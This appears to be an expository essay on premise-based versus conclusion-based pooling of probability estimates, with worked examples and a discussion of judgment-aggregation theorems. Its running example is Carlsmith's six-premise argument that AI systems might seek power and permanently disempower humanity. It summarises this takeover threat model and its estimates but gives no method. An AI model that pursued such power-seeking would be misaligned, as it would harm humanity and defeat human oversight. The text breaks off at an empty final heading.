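# Premise-based and conclusion-based pooling of multi-step AI risk estimates

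## The six-premise argument and the two ways to pool a group's answers

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for an event into one probability for the group. For a single yes-or-no event, the group only has to choose a formula. When the event is the last link of a chain and every member has given a probability for each link, the group must also choose whether to pool or multiply first. It can pool the probabilities for each link and then multiply the pooled figures, or multiply each person's probabilities and then pool the results. The two methods usually give different numbers from the same answers.

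Some well-known estimates of the risk from AI take the form of such a chain. The main example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimated how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

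### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (science, business strategy, hacking, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. The last column below shows the running product of the figures.

| | Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's figure (2021) | Running product |
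|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
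| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The six figures require quite different kinds of judgement, so someone could know a lot about one and almost nothing about another. The first is a forecast about the pace of AI progress that Carlsmith took from other work and did not argue for in the report. The 20% of doubt about premise 2 comes mostly from the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work and nobody will need a planning agent. Part of the doubt about premise 4 is that smaller failures would probably come first and give people time to react. Premise 5 requires judging how far a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is from the end of human control. Premise 6 is largely a question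 about value, and Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought about it very much.

Every figure after the first is conditional: it is a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chain rule of probability requires this. For two events it reads

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and a longer chain repeats the same step. So the 40% for premise 5 is not Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is the probability of that in a world where people have already built APS systems, had strong reasons to deploy them, found safe ones much harder to make, and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Drop those assumptions, suppose that disempowerment can come by no other road, and the figure for premise 5 is only the running product, 5.4%. A respondent who wrote 5.4% in the fifth slot would be counting the doubts about the first four steps twice, and would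 end at 0.7% instead of 5.1%.

Carlsmith's appendix contains a three-premise version that shows how the conditions affect the figures. It leaves out the premise about incentives, and the figure for the difficulty of building safe systems falls from 40% to 35%, because it now also covers worlds where the incentives are weak. (The two figures are consistent if Carlsmith would have said about 15% for those worlds: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.) The shorter chain, 65% × 35% × 20%, again comes to about 5%. The conditions are easy to lose in retelling. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats the argument as a leading formulation of the worry about power-seeking AI, but deliberately restates the premises as unconditional claims. This is fine for a philosopher challenging one premise at a time, but it would seriously mislead anyone who multiplied the premises' probabilities.

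Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers lightly, and for good reason. The product ran from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and even Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. This is partly because the probabilities are multiplied, so small shifts in the same direction compound. Someone who raises each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by a tenth (from 65% to 71.5%, from 80% to 88% and so on) and leaves the sixth alone gets a product of 8.3%.

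The 5% is also out of date, since Carlsmith put the overall probability above 10% in a note added in May 2022. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species, but sets no date. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a related danger, that before 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert's probability of this is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

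Carlsmith gave a probability for each premise, so other people can substitute their own, and he hoped that those who disagreed would do so. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did this in the Alignment Newsletter without first looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, then decided that premise 4 deserved a higher probability and moved to about 4%. Several reviewers of the report also gave a probability for every premise. Once there are enough of these sets of answers, someone will want to combine them into a single number.

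### Formulas for combining probabilities

Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities, weighted equally unless the group has reason to trust some members more. With equal weights, the linear pool of 30% and 80% is 55%.

The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted from lowest to highest. Two reports have no middle one, so by convention their median is the midpoint between them. For 30% and 80% that is 55%, the same as the mean. If a third person reports 90%, the mean becomes 67% and the median 80%.

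To find the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event does not happen, so 30% becomes 3/7, or about 0.43, and 80% becomes 4. The product of these odds is 1.71, and its square root (the nth root, for n people) is 1.31. Converting that back to a probability gives 1.31 / 2.31, or 57%, which is close to the arithmetic mean of 55%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses this same pair of reports to compare pooling rules.

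The difference grows when some of the probabilities are very small, as they often are in estimates of catastrophe. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the geometric rule as an ordinary average of log-odds (the logarithms of the odds), a scale on which probabilities near zero are spread further apart. If two people report 1% and 50%, the linear pool is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If the first person lowers their report to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only to 25%, while the geometric figure falls to 3%. Whether a group wants that sensitivity depends on whether it thinks its members can tell 1% from 0.1%.

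### Pooling the premises or pooling the conclusion

After choosing a formula, the group must still decide which probabilities to combine with it. Dietrich and List (2017) describe one procedure in general form in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The group first sets a probability for each basic event, using only the members' probabilities for that event, and these results then constrain its probabilities for everything else. For a chain of premises, premise-based pooling means combining the members' probabilities for each premise separately, then multiplying the combined probabilities.

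Conclusion-based pooling combines the members' final probabilities for the conclusion, the claim that all the steps happen. One version uses each member's own product, calculated by multiplying that member's premise probabilities. The other uses each member's direct estimate, the probability the member gives when asked about the conclusion outright.

The two procedures can disagree even in a small case. Ann and Ben are considering an argument with two premises, which they both regard as independent. Ann gives each premise a probability of 20%, and Ben gives each 80%. The group uses linear pooling with equal weights.

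| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 34% |

Premise-based pooling multiplies the two averages, 50% and 50%, to get 25%. Conclusion-based pooling averages the two products to get 34%. Both calculations are correct, and neither Ann nor Ben has made a mistake.

Asking members directly about the conclusion can produce a different group figure. Suppose Ann says 10% and Ben says 70%, for an average of 40%. A person's direct estimate can differ from the product of their premise probabilities, sometimes for good reason. Carlsmith's product was about 5%, but he would have added perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't meet one of the premises, such as a case where someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive to do so. The product was therefore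 a lower bound on the risk he cared about. Many people also suspect that multiplying many probabilities makes the total too low, an alleged error called the multiple-stage fallacy. A group that pools "final figures" therefore needs to know whether its members have given products or direct estimates.

The pooling formula can also change which procedure gives the higher answer. If Ann and Ben use the geometric mean of odds, each premise still pools to 50%, and the premise-based figure is still 25%. But their conclusions of 4% and 64% now pool to 21%, so the conclusion-based figure is lower. To interpret a group's averaged estimate, readers therefore need to know whether the group pooled premises or conclusions and which formula it used.

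### Two kinds of correlation

"Correlation" can mean two different things here. In the most natural sense, correlation between the premises doesn't explain the gap between 25% and 34%, because Ann and Ben both think the premises are independent.

Two premises are dependent in a person's view if that person thinks one is more or less likely when the other is true. In Dietrich and List's example, a forecaster who gives a probability to "rain or heat" has to consider how likely rain is, how likely heat is, and whether the two tend to come together. Suppose Ann still gives each premise 20% overall, but now thinks the second would be 50% likely if the first were true. Her probability for both is 20% × 50%, or 10%, and multiplying her two overall figures would wrongly give 4%. Conditional premises like Carlsmith's are meant to prevent this error. Each person estimates how likely a step is given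 the earlier ones, so their answers already include the dependence and they can safely multiply them.

A group's answers covary across people when those who give a high figure for one premise tend to give high figures for the others. Here, Ben gives 80% for both premises and Ann gives 20% for both. If they swapped their answers to the second premise, the group would still have the same four answers, but Ann's would be 20% and 80% and Ben's would be 80% and 20%. The average for each premise would still be 50%, so premise-based pooling would still give 25%. But each person's product would be 16%, so conclusion-based pooling would give 16%, down from 34%.

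Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. The members of a group could agree on every figure while each thinks the premises depend heavily on one another, or they could split into optimists and pessimists who all regard the premises as unrelated. Careful conditional wording accounts for the dependence each person sees between the premises, but it doesn't address the split between optimists and pessimists.

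Suppose Ann and Ben are a panel and publish their average estimates, 50% for each premise and 34% for the conclusion. A reader who multiplies the premises will get 25% and ask why the panel's figure is higher. The panel could reply that, as a group, it considers the premises dependent, but that would be odd when both members deny it. If the panel publishes 25% instead, its conclusion will follow from its premises but will be nine percentage points below the average of the members' own estimates for the conclusion.

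Which figure a group should report depends on what the figure is for and what the members' answers represent. A funder deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a good probability for the catastrophe and may care little about the steps. A panel that has to defend its reasoning in public, or to say which step most needs work, has more use for step probabilities that multiply to the reported probability of the conclusion. On Tammet and colleagues' analysis, averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases of which only one applies. If either Ann's whole picture or Ben's is right, with even chances, the probability of the conclusion is the average of 4% and 64%, or 34%. Other situations call for other rules, and Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the choice depends partly on whether the members are working from shared information or each have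 some of their own.

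## The discursive dilemma: majority votes on premises and on conclusions

Ann and Ben's two group figures, 25% and 34%, differ by nine points, and many readers could accept either. But when members vote yes or no and the majority decides, voting on the premises can produce the opposite verdict from voting on the conclusion. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges.

### Three judges and a contract

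Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

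Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority answers in the bottom row are that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. No judge who applies the law correctly could hold all three views. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 3 supports both.

The court can avoid the contradiction in two ways. Under premise-based voting, the judges vote separately on the contract and on the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under conclusion-based voting, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant is not liable.

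Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds early versions of the puzzle in work by Vacca from 1922 and Guilbaud from 1952. The modern discussion began in 1986 with the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who published the contract example in 1993. Lawyers called the puzzle the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine determines which questions the court treats as premises. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that wants reasons for its decisions can face the problem, and he called this general version the discursive dilemma.

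List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example from outside the courts. Three people who own the company they work for are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each owner rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and premise-based voting commits the company to forgoing the pay rise even though all three owners oppose this.

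The dilemma can arise only when a rule connects at least three questions. Anyone who finds the defendant liable also finds that there was a contract, so if a majority finds liability, a majority also finds a contract. But the rule that contract and breach together mean liability connects three answers, and majorities can break it even when no individual does. Grandi proves that majority voting is guaranteed to respect a rule exactly when the rule can be rewritten as a list of conditions that each involve at most two answers. Condorcet's much older voting paradox has the same structure, since majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks a rule about three comparisons.

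To calculate how often a group should expect this, List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, started by assuming that each voter is equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither. The chance of a contradiction is then 9.4% for three voters (one must accept both premises and the other two a different premise each, which gives 6 × 0.25³) and approaches 25% in large groups. These figures are very sensitive to the starting assumption. If the four probabilities are 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the chance is 71% for 101 voters and approaches 100% as the group grows.

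There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study of three related environmental measures on the California ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. If they had also voted on a conclusion that followed from the three results, the group would probably have contradicted itself.

### The List and Pettit theorem

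Replacing majority rule with another formula can't solve this problem without giving up at least one condition that most people would want. List and Pettit proved that no procedure meets all six of their conditions, three on the procedure and three on the group's answers. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

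| Condition | What it requires | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of logically coherent individual answers. | keeps | keeps |
| Anonymity | If members swap their sets of answers, the result stays the same. | keeps | keeps |
| Systematicity | The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. | gives up | gives up |
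| Completeness | For each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. | keeps | gives up |
| Consistency | The group never accepts a proposition and its negation. | keeps | keeps |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from its other answers. | keeps | keeps |

The three-judge case shows why the theorem holds. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two judges they are, and systematicity requires propositions with equal support to get the same treatment, so the court has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept that the defendant is liable, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant is liable. That implies there was a contract, which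 the court has declined to accept. The proof is shorter for a group with an even number of members. If half accept the conclusion and half reject it, the conclusion and its denial have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

Premise-based voting avoids inconsistency by giving up systematicity. Two judges support "breach" and two support "not liable", but the court follows the first pair and overrules the second. Conclusion-based voting also gives up systematicity, because it counts the votes for "not liable" and ignores the equal number for "contract". It gives up completeness too, because the court releases the defendant without deciding whether there was a contract or a breach. The court could fill the gap by rejecting one of the premises, but each has the same two-to-one support, so the votes provide no basis for choosing which one to reject.

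List and Pettit call systematicity a demanding condition, and it is the easiest one to challenge, since there is no obvious reason to treat a verdict and the findings behind it alike. Still, the theorem is useful because it shows what a group gives up under each alternative. A group could let one person decide everything, which gives up anonymity. It could also accept only propositions with very large majorities. If there are k propositions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees that the accepted propositions don't contradict one another. For the three judges that means unanimity, and the court would decide nothing. For Carlsmith's six premises and their conclusion it means more than six-sevenths of the panel, or about 86%.

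The remaining way to avoid the dilemma depends on the pattern of opinion. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the middle person on every proposition, so its views are consistent because that person's are. List proved this in 2001. A group that runs from thorough optimists to thorough pessimists has this pattern, so it never faces the discursive dilemma when it votes. Averaging its members' probabilities can still produce a conflict, as it did for Ann and Ben.

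### Reasons and outcomes

Pettit argues for voting on premises on grounds of accountability. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz summarise his argument as a demand that citizens be able to contest a public decision by questioning the reasons for it. Premise votes put those reasons on record. If the court finds the defendant liable because majorities saw a contract and a breach, the defendant can appeal against either finding. If the court votes only on liability and releases the defendant, the plaintiff has no agreed reason to contest, because one of the two judges in the majority saw no breach and the other saw no contract.

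List and Pettit point out that a group that acts over a long period has a further reason to care about its premises. People outside the group can rely on its commitments only if it treats them as premises for later decisions. For example, the members of a political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier decisions may already settle the September question, so a fresh majority vote could leave the party with an inconsistent programme.

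The safety guard example is awkward for this view, because it seems perverse for the company to make a sacrifice that all three owners think is a bad idea. A defender of premise-based voting can reply that each owner's opposition rests on a judgement the other two reject, such as that the guard wouldn't work. This reply is better for some premises than for others. Two colleagues may well know better than a third whether a guard works, but they are less likely to know better whether the third can bear the loss of pay.

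A group might want to vote on each premise separately while guaranteeing that a unanimous view on the conclusion always stands. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* examines rules that combine separate decisions on the premises with respect for unanimity on everything else. It gives the exact logical conditions under which any such rule must let one member, or a small set of members, control the result.

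The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose the premises. In the contract case, the law does so. List and Pettit argue that elsewhere nothing marks a proposition as a premise, and that people reason in both directions. One person accepts Carlsmith's six premises in turn and concludes that catastrophe will happen, while another is sure that it won't happen and concludes that at least one premise must be false. Choosing to vote on the premises favours the first person's way of reasoning.

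People who agree on the direction of an argument can still divide it up differently, and Bovens and Rabinowicz show that premise-based voting may then give different results. Suppose the conclusion is "A or B, and also C or D". One member accepts A and C, another accepts B and D, and the third accepts none of the four. If they vote on the four claims separately, each claim fails by two to one, so the conclusion fails. If they vote on "A or B" and on "C or D", both pass by two to one, so the conclusion passes. Carlsmith's argument has a six-premise version and a three-premise version, so a panel would have to pick one before voting, and its choice could decide the outcome. Conclusion-based voting doesn't have this problem, because members vote on the same final claim however the argument is divided.

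Premise votes are also easier to manipulate. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so believes that the defendant should go free. Under premise-based voting the court will find the defendant liable, but Judge 1 can prevent this by voting insincerely that there was no contract, so that this premise fails by two to one. Under conclusion-based voting Judge 1 has no reason to misreport anything. However, Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a vote on the conclusion hides the members' reasoning, so they may ignore the agreed criteria or add private ones. In their example, a university department should judge a tenure candidate on teaching and research, but some members might look only at the research.

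The argument from reasons is therefore strongest when an outside authority has fixed the premises, the questions are factual and the group has to justify its decision. A panel on AI risk usually meets only some of these conditions. It may well have to justify its decision, but the premises come from whoever wrote the risk argument.

### Which vote finds the truth

A procedure that is easy to challenge can still be right more often than its rivals. To compare accuracy, researchers start from Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If an odd number of voters each have the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

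If three voters each have a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of one another and of their own other answers, the majority has a 78.4% chance of being right about a given premise. This is the sum of the chances that all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) and that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%).

Suppose both premises are true, so the right verdict is yes. Premise-based voting reaches it only if the majority is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.784², or 61%. Under conclusion-based voting, a voter votes yes only if they are right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%. The probability that at least two of the three vote yes is 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³, also about 49%.

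If exactly one premise is true, the right verdict is no. Premise-based voting is wrong only if the majority accepts both the true premise (78.4%) and the false one (21.6%). That happens 17% of the time, so premise-based voting is right 83% of the time. An individual voter wrongly accepts both premises with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and a majority of three does so 11% of the time. Conclusion-based voting is therefore right 89% of the time.

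| Which premises are true | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

List shows that this pattern is general. Any majority that accepts the whole conclusion also accepts each premise, so the conclusion passes under premise-based voting whenever it passes under conclusion-based voting, and sometimes when it doesn't. Premise-based voting is therefore more likely to accept a true conclusion, but also more likely to accept a false one.

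If both premises are true, adding voters widens the gap between the two procedures. The accuracy of premise-based voting tends to 100%, because each voter has a 70% chance of judging a given premise correctly, which is above one half. The accuracy of conclusion-based voting tends to zero, because each voter has only a 49% chance of accepting the conclusion, and a larger group is more likely to have a majority against it. This decline is slow at first. The chance of a correct yes is still 42% with 101 voters, and falls to 2% with about 10,000. If at least one premise is false, the accuracy of both procedures tends to 100%.

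For two premises, the accuracy threshold is the square root of one half, or about 71%. Voters who are more accurate than that on each premise will be right about both more than half the time, and a large group of them will reach the right conclusion whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion. For k premises, List puts the threshold at the kth root of one half, which rises quickly as premises are added. With six premises, as in Carlsmith's argument, it is 89%. If all six were true and each member of a large panel were right about each one 85% of the time, only 38% of the members would accept all six, and the panel would almost certainly reject the true conclusion if it voted on it directly.

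Which procedure is more accurate overall depends on how likely the premises are to be true. If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, the three voters are right about 81% of the time with either procedure. At 70%, they are right 74% of the time with premise-based voting and 70% with conclusion-based voting. At 30%, the figures are 87% and 89%. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare how well the two procedures track the truth in full in *Democratic answers to complex questions*. Their shorter paper shows the results for groups of 3, 11 and 101. Premise-based voting is usually better, but conclusion-based voting tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very accurate and the premises are unlikely to be true.

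When the premises are unlikely to be true, much of that advantage comes from how often conclusion-based voting produces a no. If each premise has only a 30% chance of being true, the conclusion is false 91% of the time, so a group that always answered no without voting would be right more often than one using either procedure. The advantage is therefore a weak reason to choose conclusion-based voting if the group's job is to warn of a rare catastrophe.

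Many of the extra correct answers are right for the wrong reasons. When exactly one premise is true, a voter who rejects it and accepts the false one still reaches the correct verdict of no. Suppose we count a success only when the group gets every premise right. For conclusion-based voting, this means that a majority of the voters are each right about both premises. Accuracy in the example is then 61% for premise-based voting and 49% for conclusion-based voting, whichever premises are true. Conclusion-based voting reached the correct verdict 89% of the time when exactly one premise was true, so about 40 of those percentage points come from cases in which fewer than two voters were right about both premises.

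Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise-based voting is always at least as good by this stricter standard. If the same majority is right about both premises, then each premise has a majority that is right about it, but the reverse need not hold. The stricter standard matters to Pettit and other supporters of deliberative democracy, who want public decisions to rest on reasons that citizens can examine. Someone who thinks that knowledge is true belief from a reliable method may prefer whichever procedure is right more often. In practice, the standard matters most to a group that will reuse its findings on the premises.

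A group can also use a procedure between these two. The method in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) scores each yes as 1 and each no as 0, averages the members' scores, and picks the logically consistent set of answers closest to that average. The group chooses how much weight to give the conclusion when measuring the distance. With no weight on the conclusion, the method is premise-based voting, and as the weight grows without limit, it becomes conclusion-based voting. When both premises are true, a large group reaches the right verdict if its members' accuracy on each premise is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% with no weight on the conclusion, 62% if the conclusion counts as much as a premise, and 71% if only the conclusion counts.

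Hartmann and colleagues found the same exception for small groups. In simulations with members who were right only 56% of the time, premise-based voting too often accepted a false conclusion, because a small group can easily reach a majority for a premise by luck. They also tested a case in which a mistaken yes does more harm than a mistaken no, such as building a harbour that turns out to damage a marine reserve. With 11 members who were each 70% accurate, and premises that each had a 70% chance of being true, premise-based voting still gave the best expected result. For a panel on catastrophic risk, a mistaken no may well do more harm than a mistaken yes. That would strengthen the case for voting on premises, which does at least as well as voting on the conclusion whenever the conclusion is true.

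All these results assume that people vote for what they believe. But even voters who all want the right verdict may have a reason not to, because a single vote matters only when the others are nearly evenly divided, and that division is evidence about the answer. Allowing for this, de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, prove that the best outcome under premise-based voting is never worse than the best under conclusion-based voting, whatever the size of the group, and in some cases it is strictly better. In their proof, premise voters imitate a vote on the conclusion. In an argument like the contract case, anyone who would have voted no marks every premise false, and anyone who would have voted yes marks every premise true.

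In large groups, however, de Clippel and Eliaz find that this advantage almost always disappears. For example, suppose the voters with 70% accuracy always vote yes on the conclusion when they accept both premises, and vote yes one time in five otherwise. The expected share of yes votes then rises from 49% to 59% if both premises are true, and is 37% if only one is true and 27% if neither is. A large enough group therefore gets the right verdict in every case. Voting this way corrects for the bias towards no, but voters need some idea of how accurate they are, and some have to vote against their own opinion. A panel of experts who give their honest views is closer to List's model, where the bias remains.

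List also warns that the results depend heavily on each person's errors being independent across premises. Suppose instead that each of the three voters has a 70% chance of being right about both premises and is otherwise wrong about both. If both premises are true, every voter accepts both or neither. The same majority then decides the premises and the conclusion, so either procedure is right 78% of the time.

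## From votes to probabilities: what pooling preserves and what it loses

The court's contradiction disappears if the judges report probabilities and the court averages them. Suppose each judge is certain of every answer, so that a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%. The averages are 67% for a valid contract, 67% for a breach and 33% for liability. These figures are coherent because when two claims each have a probability of 67%, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Majority voting creates the contradiction by rounding the first two averages up to yes and the third down to no.

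The same holds for any group. A person's view of an argument with two premises consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of true and false, which add up to 100%. If the group averages each of the four, the averages also add up to 100%. The average for any other claim is then the sum of the averages for the combinations that make it true. The figures below are for Ann, who gave both premises 20%, and Ben, who gave both 80%.

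| | Both true | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4% | 16% | 16% | 64% |
| Ben | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Average | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

The group has to use the same weights for the premises and the conclusion. If it took Ann's 20% for the first premise and Ben's 64% for the conclusion, the conclusion would be more probable than one of its premises. The formula also matters, because the geometric mean of odds, applied to each of the four columns separately, gives 21.4%, 16%, 16% and 21.4%, which add up to about 75% instead of 100%.

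The conflict returns when the group calculates the conclusion's probability by multiplying its average probabilities for the premises. The court's two averages of 67% multiply to 44%, but its average for liability is 33%. Ann and Ben's averages multiply to 25%, but their average for the conclusion is 34%. In both cases, either figure is coherent with the premise averages. For example, two premises at 50% each are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50% for the conclusion. Multiplying gives 25%, the only value in that range that treats the premises as independent.

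### What the premise-based approach requires

Dietrich and List work out what a group commits itself to when it settles the premises first. Their central condition, independence on premises, requires the group's probability for each premise to depend only on the members' probabilities for that premise. The group could still take an average or a median, and it could use different formulas for different premises.

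They give three reasons for the condition. First, a person's belief about a premise may influence their other beliefs without being influenced by them, in which case the other beliefs add no information about the premise. The second reason is Pettit's idea of a group that reasons from premises to conclusions as a rational individual would. Third, we can define a premise as a claim for which the condition is desirable. The third reason can't persuade anyone who doubts the condition. The first is doubtful for AI risk, because someone who is sure that catastrophe won't happen may lower their probability for a premise to fit that belief. The group would then need to know their belief about the conclusion to interpret their probability for the premise.

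Dietrich and List combine this condition with a requirement to preserve consensus. It concerns only certainty, and comes in three grades.

| Grade | The group must share a unanimous certainty about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | any claim at all | At least one of the six premises is false. |
| Conditional, on premises | one premise given another | If premise 2 is true, so is premise 3. |
| On premises | a single premise | Premise 1 is true. |

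The result also depends on how the premises are related. A set of premises is nested if they can stand in a line so that each one implies the next. Dietrich and List prove that if there are at least three premises and they are not nested, independence on premises and global consensus preservation force the group to use linear pooling on the premises, with the same weights for each one. (Their exact condition is more than four events, counting each premise and its denial but leaving out anything impossible or certain.)

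Suppose every member of a group is certain that exactly one of three premises is true, but they disagree about which. Each member's three probabilities add up to 100%. The group has to share that certainty, so its own probabilities must also add up to 100%, however the members divide theirs. Dietrich and List show that the group must use one formula for all the premises, and that only weighted averages always give the right total. The median can give the wrong total. If three members are each certain of a different premise, the median for every premise is 0%, and the group becomes certain that none of them is true.

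When every claim counts as a premise, the theorem reduces to a classic result from the early 1980s, which *Consensus in Motion* (2025) restates for sets of logical formulas.

### Why votes lead to dictatorship instead

For yes-or-no votes, the corresponding conditions allow only dictatorship. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, explain the difference by treating a vote as a probability that can only be 0% or 100%. The group's vote must also be 0% or 100%, whereas a group probability can take any value in between. A weighted average of divided votes usually falls in between, and the only way to prevent this for every possible split is to give one member all the weight.

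The voting result can apply even when the premises have no logical connection with one another, because *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* allows the necessary connections to run through other claims on the agenda. The result doesn't apply to the simple contract case, where the judges consider only whether there was a contract, whether it was breached and whether both are true. There, the court can adopt a rule that accepts a premise only when every judge accepts it. The court will then never overrule a unanimous view on liability, and nobody is a dictator, though any judge can veto a premise. The same rule would have stopped the three owners from buying a safety guard that none of them wanted.

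A group that starts from probabilities but has to finish with a yes or a no can still contradict itself. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) studies procedures that accept a claim when its pooled probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the court's averages of 67%, 67% and 33% lead it to accept both premises and reject the conclusion, which is the original contradiction.

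Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, describe the few pooling rules that remain if a group must judge every combination of claims, treat each claim separately, respect unanimous certainty and accept whatever follows from its answers. Under each of these rules, the group accepts a claim exactly when every member of some fixed set is certain of it. If all members have equal standing, that set is the whole group. If nobody on an AI risk panel is certain of any substantial claim, the panel would therefore accept none.

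### Separate premises and cumulative stages

Whether the averaging theorem applies to a six-step argument depends on how we describe the steps. If the six premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them can be true or false, they are not nested. The premises and their denials make twelve events, so a group that satisfies global consensus preservation must use linear pooling on the premises.

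Weaker grades of consensus preservation don't have this effect. Under the conditional grade, the group must use one formula for all six premises, but that formula doesn't have to be an average. Under the weakest grade, the group could average the answers to premise 1 and take the median for premise 2. Ann and Ben's argument is also too small for the theorem, because two premises and their denials make exactly four events.

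The group could instead describe the same argument as cumulative stages: step 1 happens, steps 1 and 2 happen, and so on up to all six. There are still twelve events, but each stage implies the one before it, so the premises are nested and linearity no longer follows. The group could then take the median at every stage. Each person's probabilities can only stay level or fall from one stage to the next, so the medians do the same and the results are coherent. The medians also preserve unanimous certainty. If everyone is certain that step 4 will follow the first three, each person gives the third and fourth stages the same probability, so the two medians are equal.

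This extra freedom helps if members might misreport. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) considers forecasts of a quantity, where the nested claims take the form "the value is at most 10". Rules designed to remove the incentive to misreport can satisfy independence on those claims, but the only such rules that satisfy it on every claim are dictatorships.

With cumulative stages, the last premise is the conclusion, so a group that pools the stages separately also pools its members' final figures for the conclusion. Carlsmith's argument doesn't quite fit either description, because all his figures after the first are conditional probabilities and the theorem concerns the probabilities of events.

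Even when the six premises are logically independent, the theorem supports averaging the members' probabilities for each premise but not the usual next step of multiplying the averages. Suppose one member is certain that premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false, and another is certain of the reverse. Both are certain that the conclusion is false. But each of the two premises averages 50%, so if both members are certain that the other four are true, multiplying gives the conclusion a probability of 25%. This violates both global consensus preservation, which the theorem assumed, and the conditional grade. To respect the members' certainty, the group would have to take into account that neither of them thinks the two premises are true together. Dietrich and List's approach allows this because its second step can use an estimate of how the premises are correlated instead of plain multiplication.

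### When everyone agrees about the conclusion

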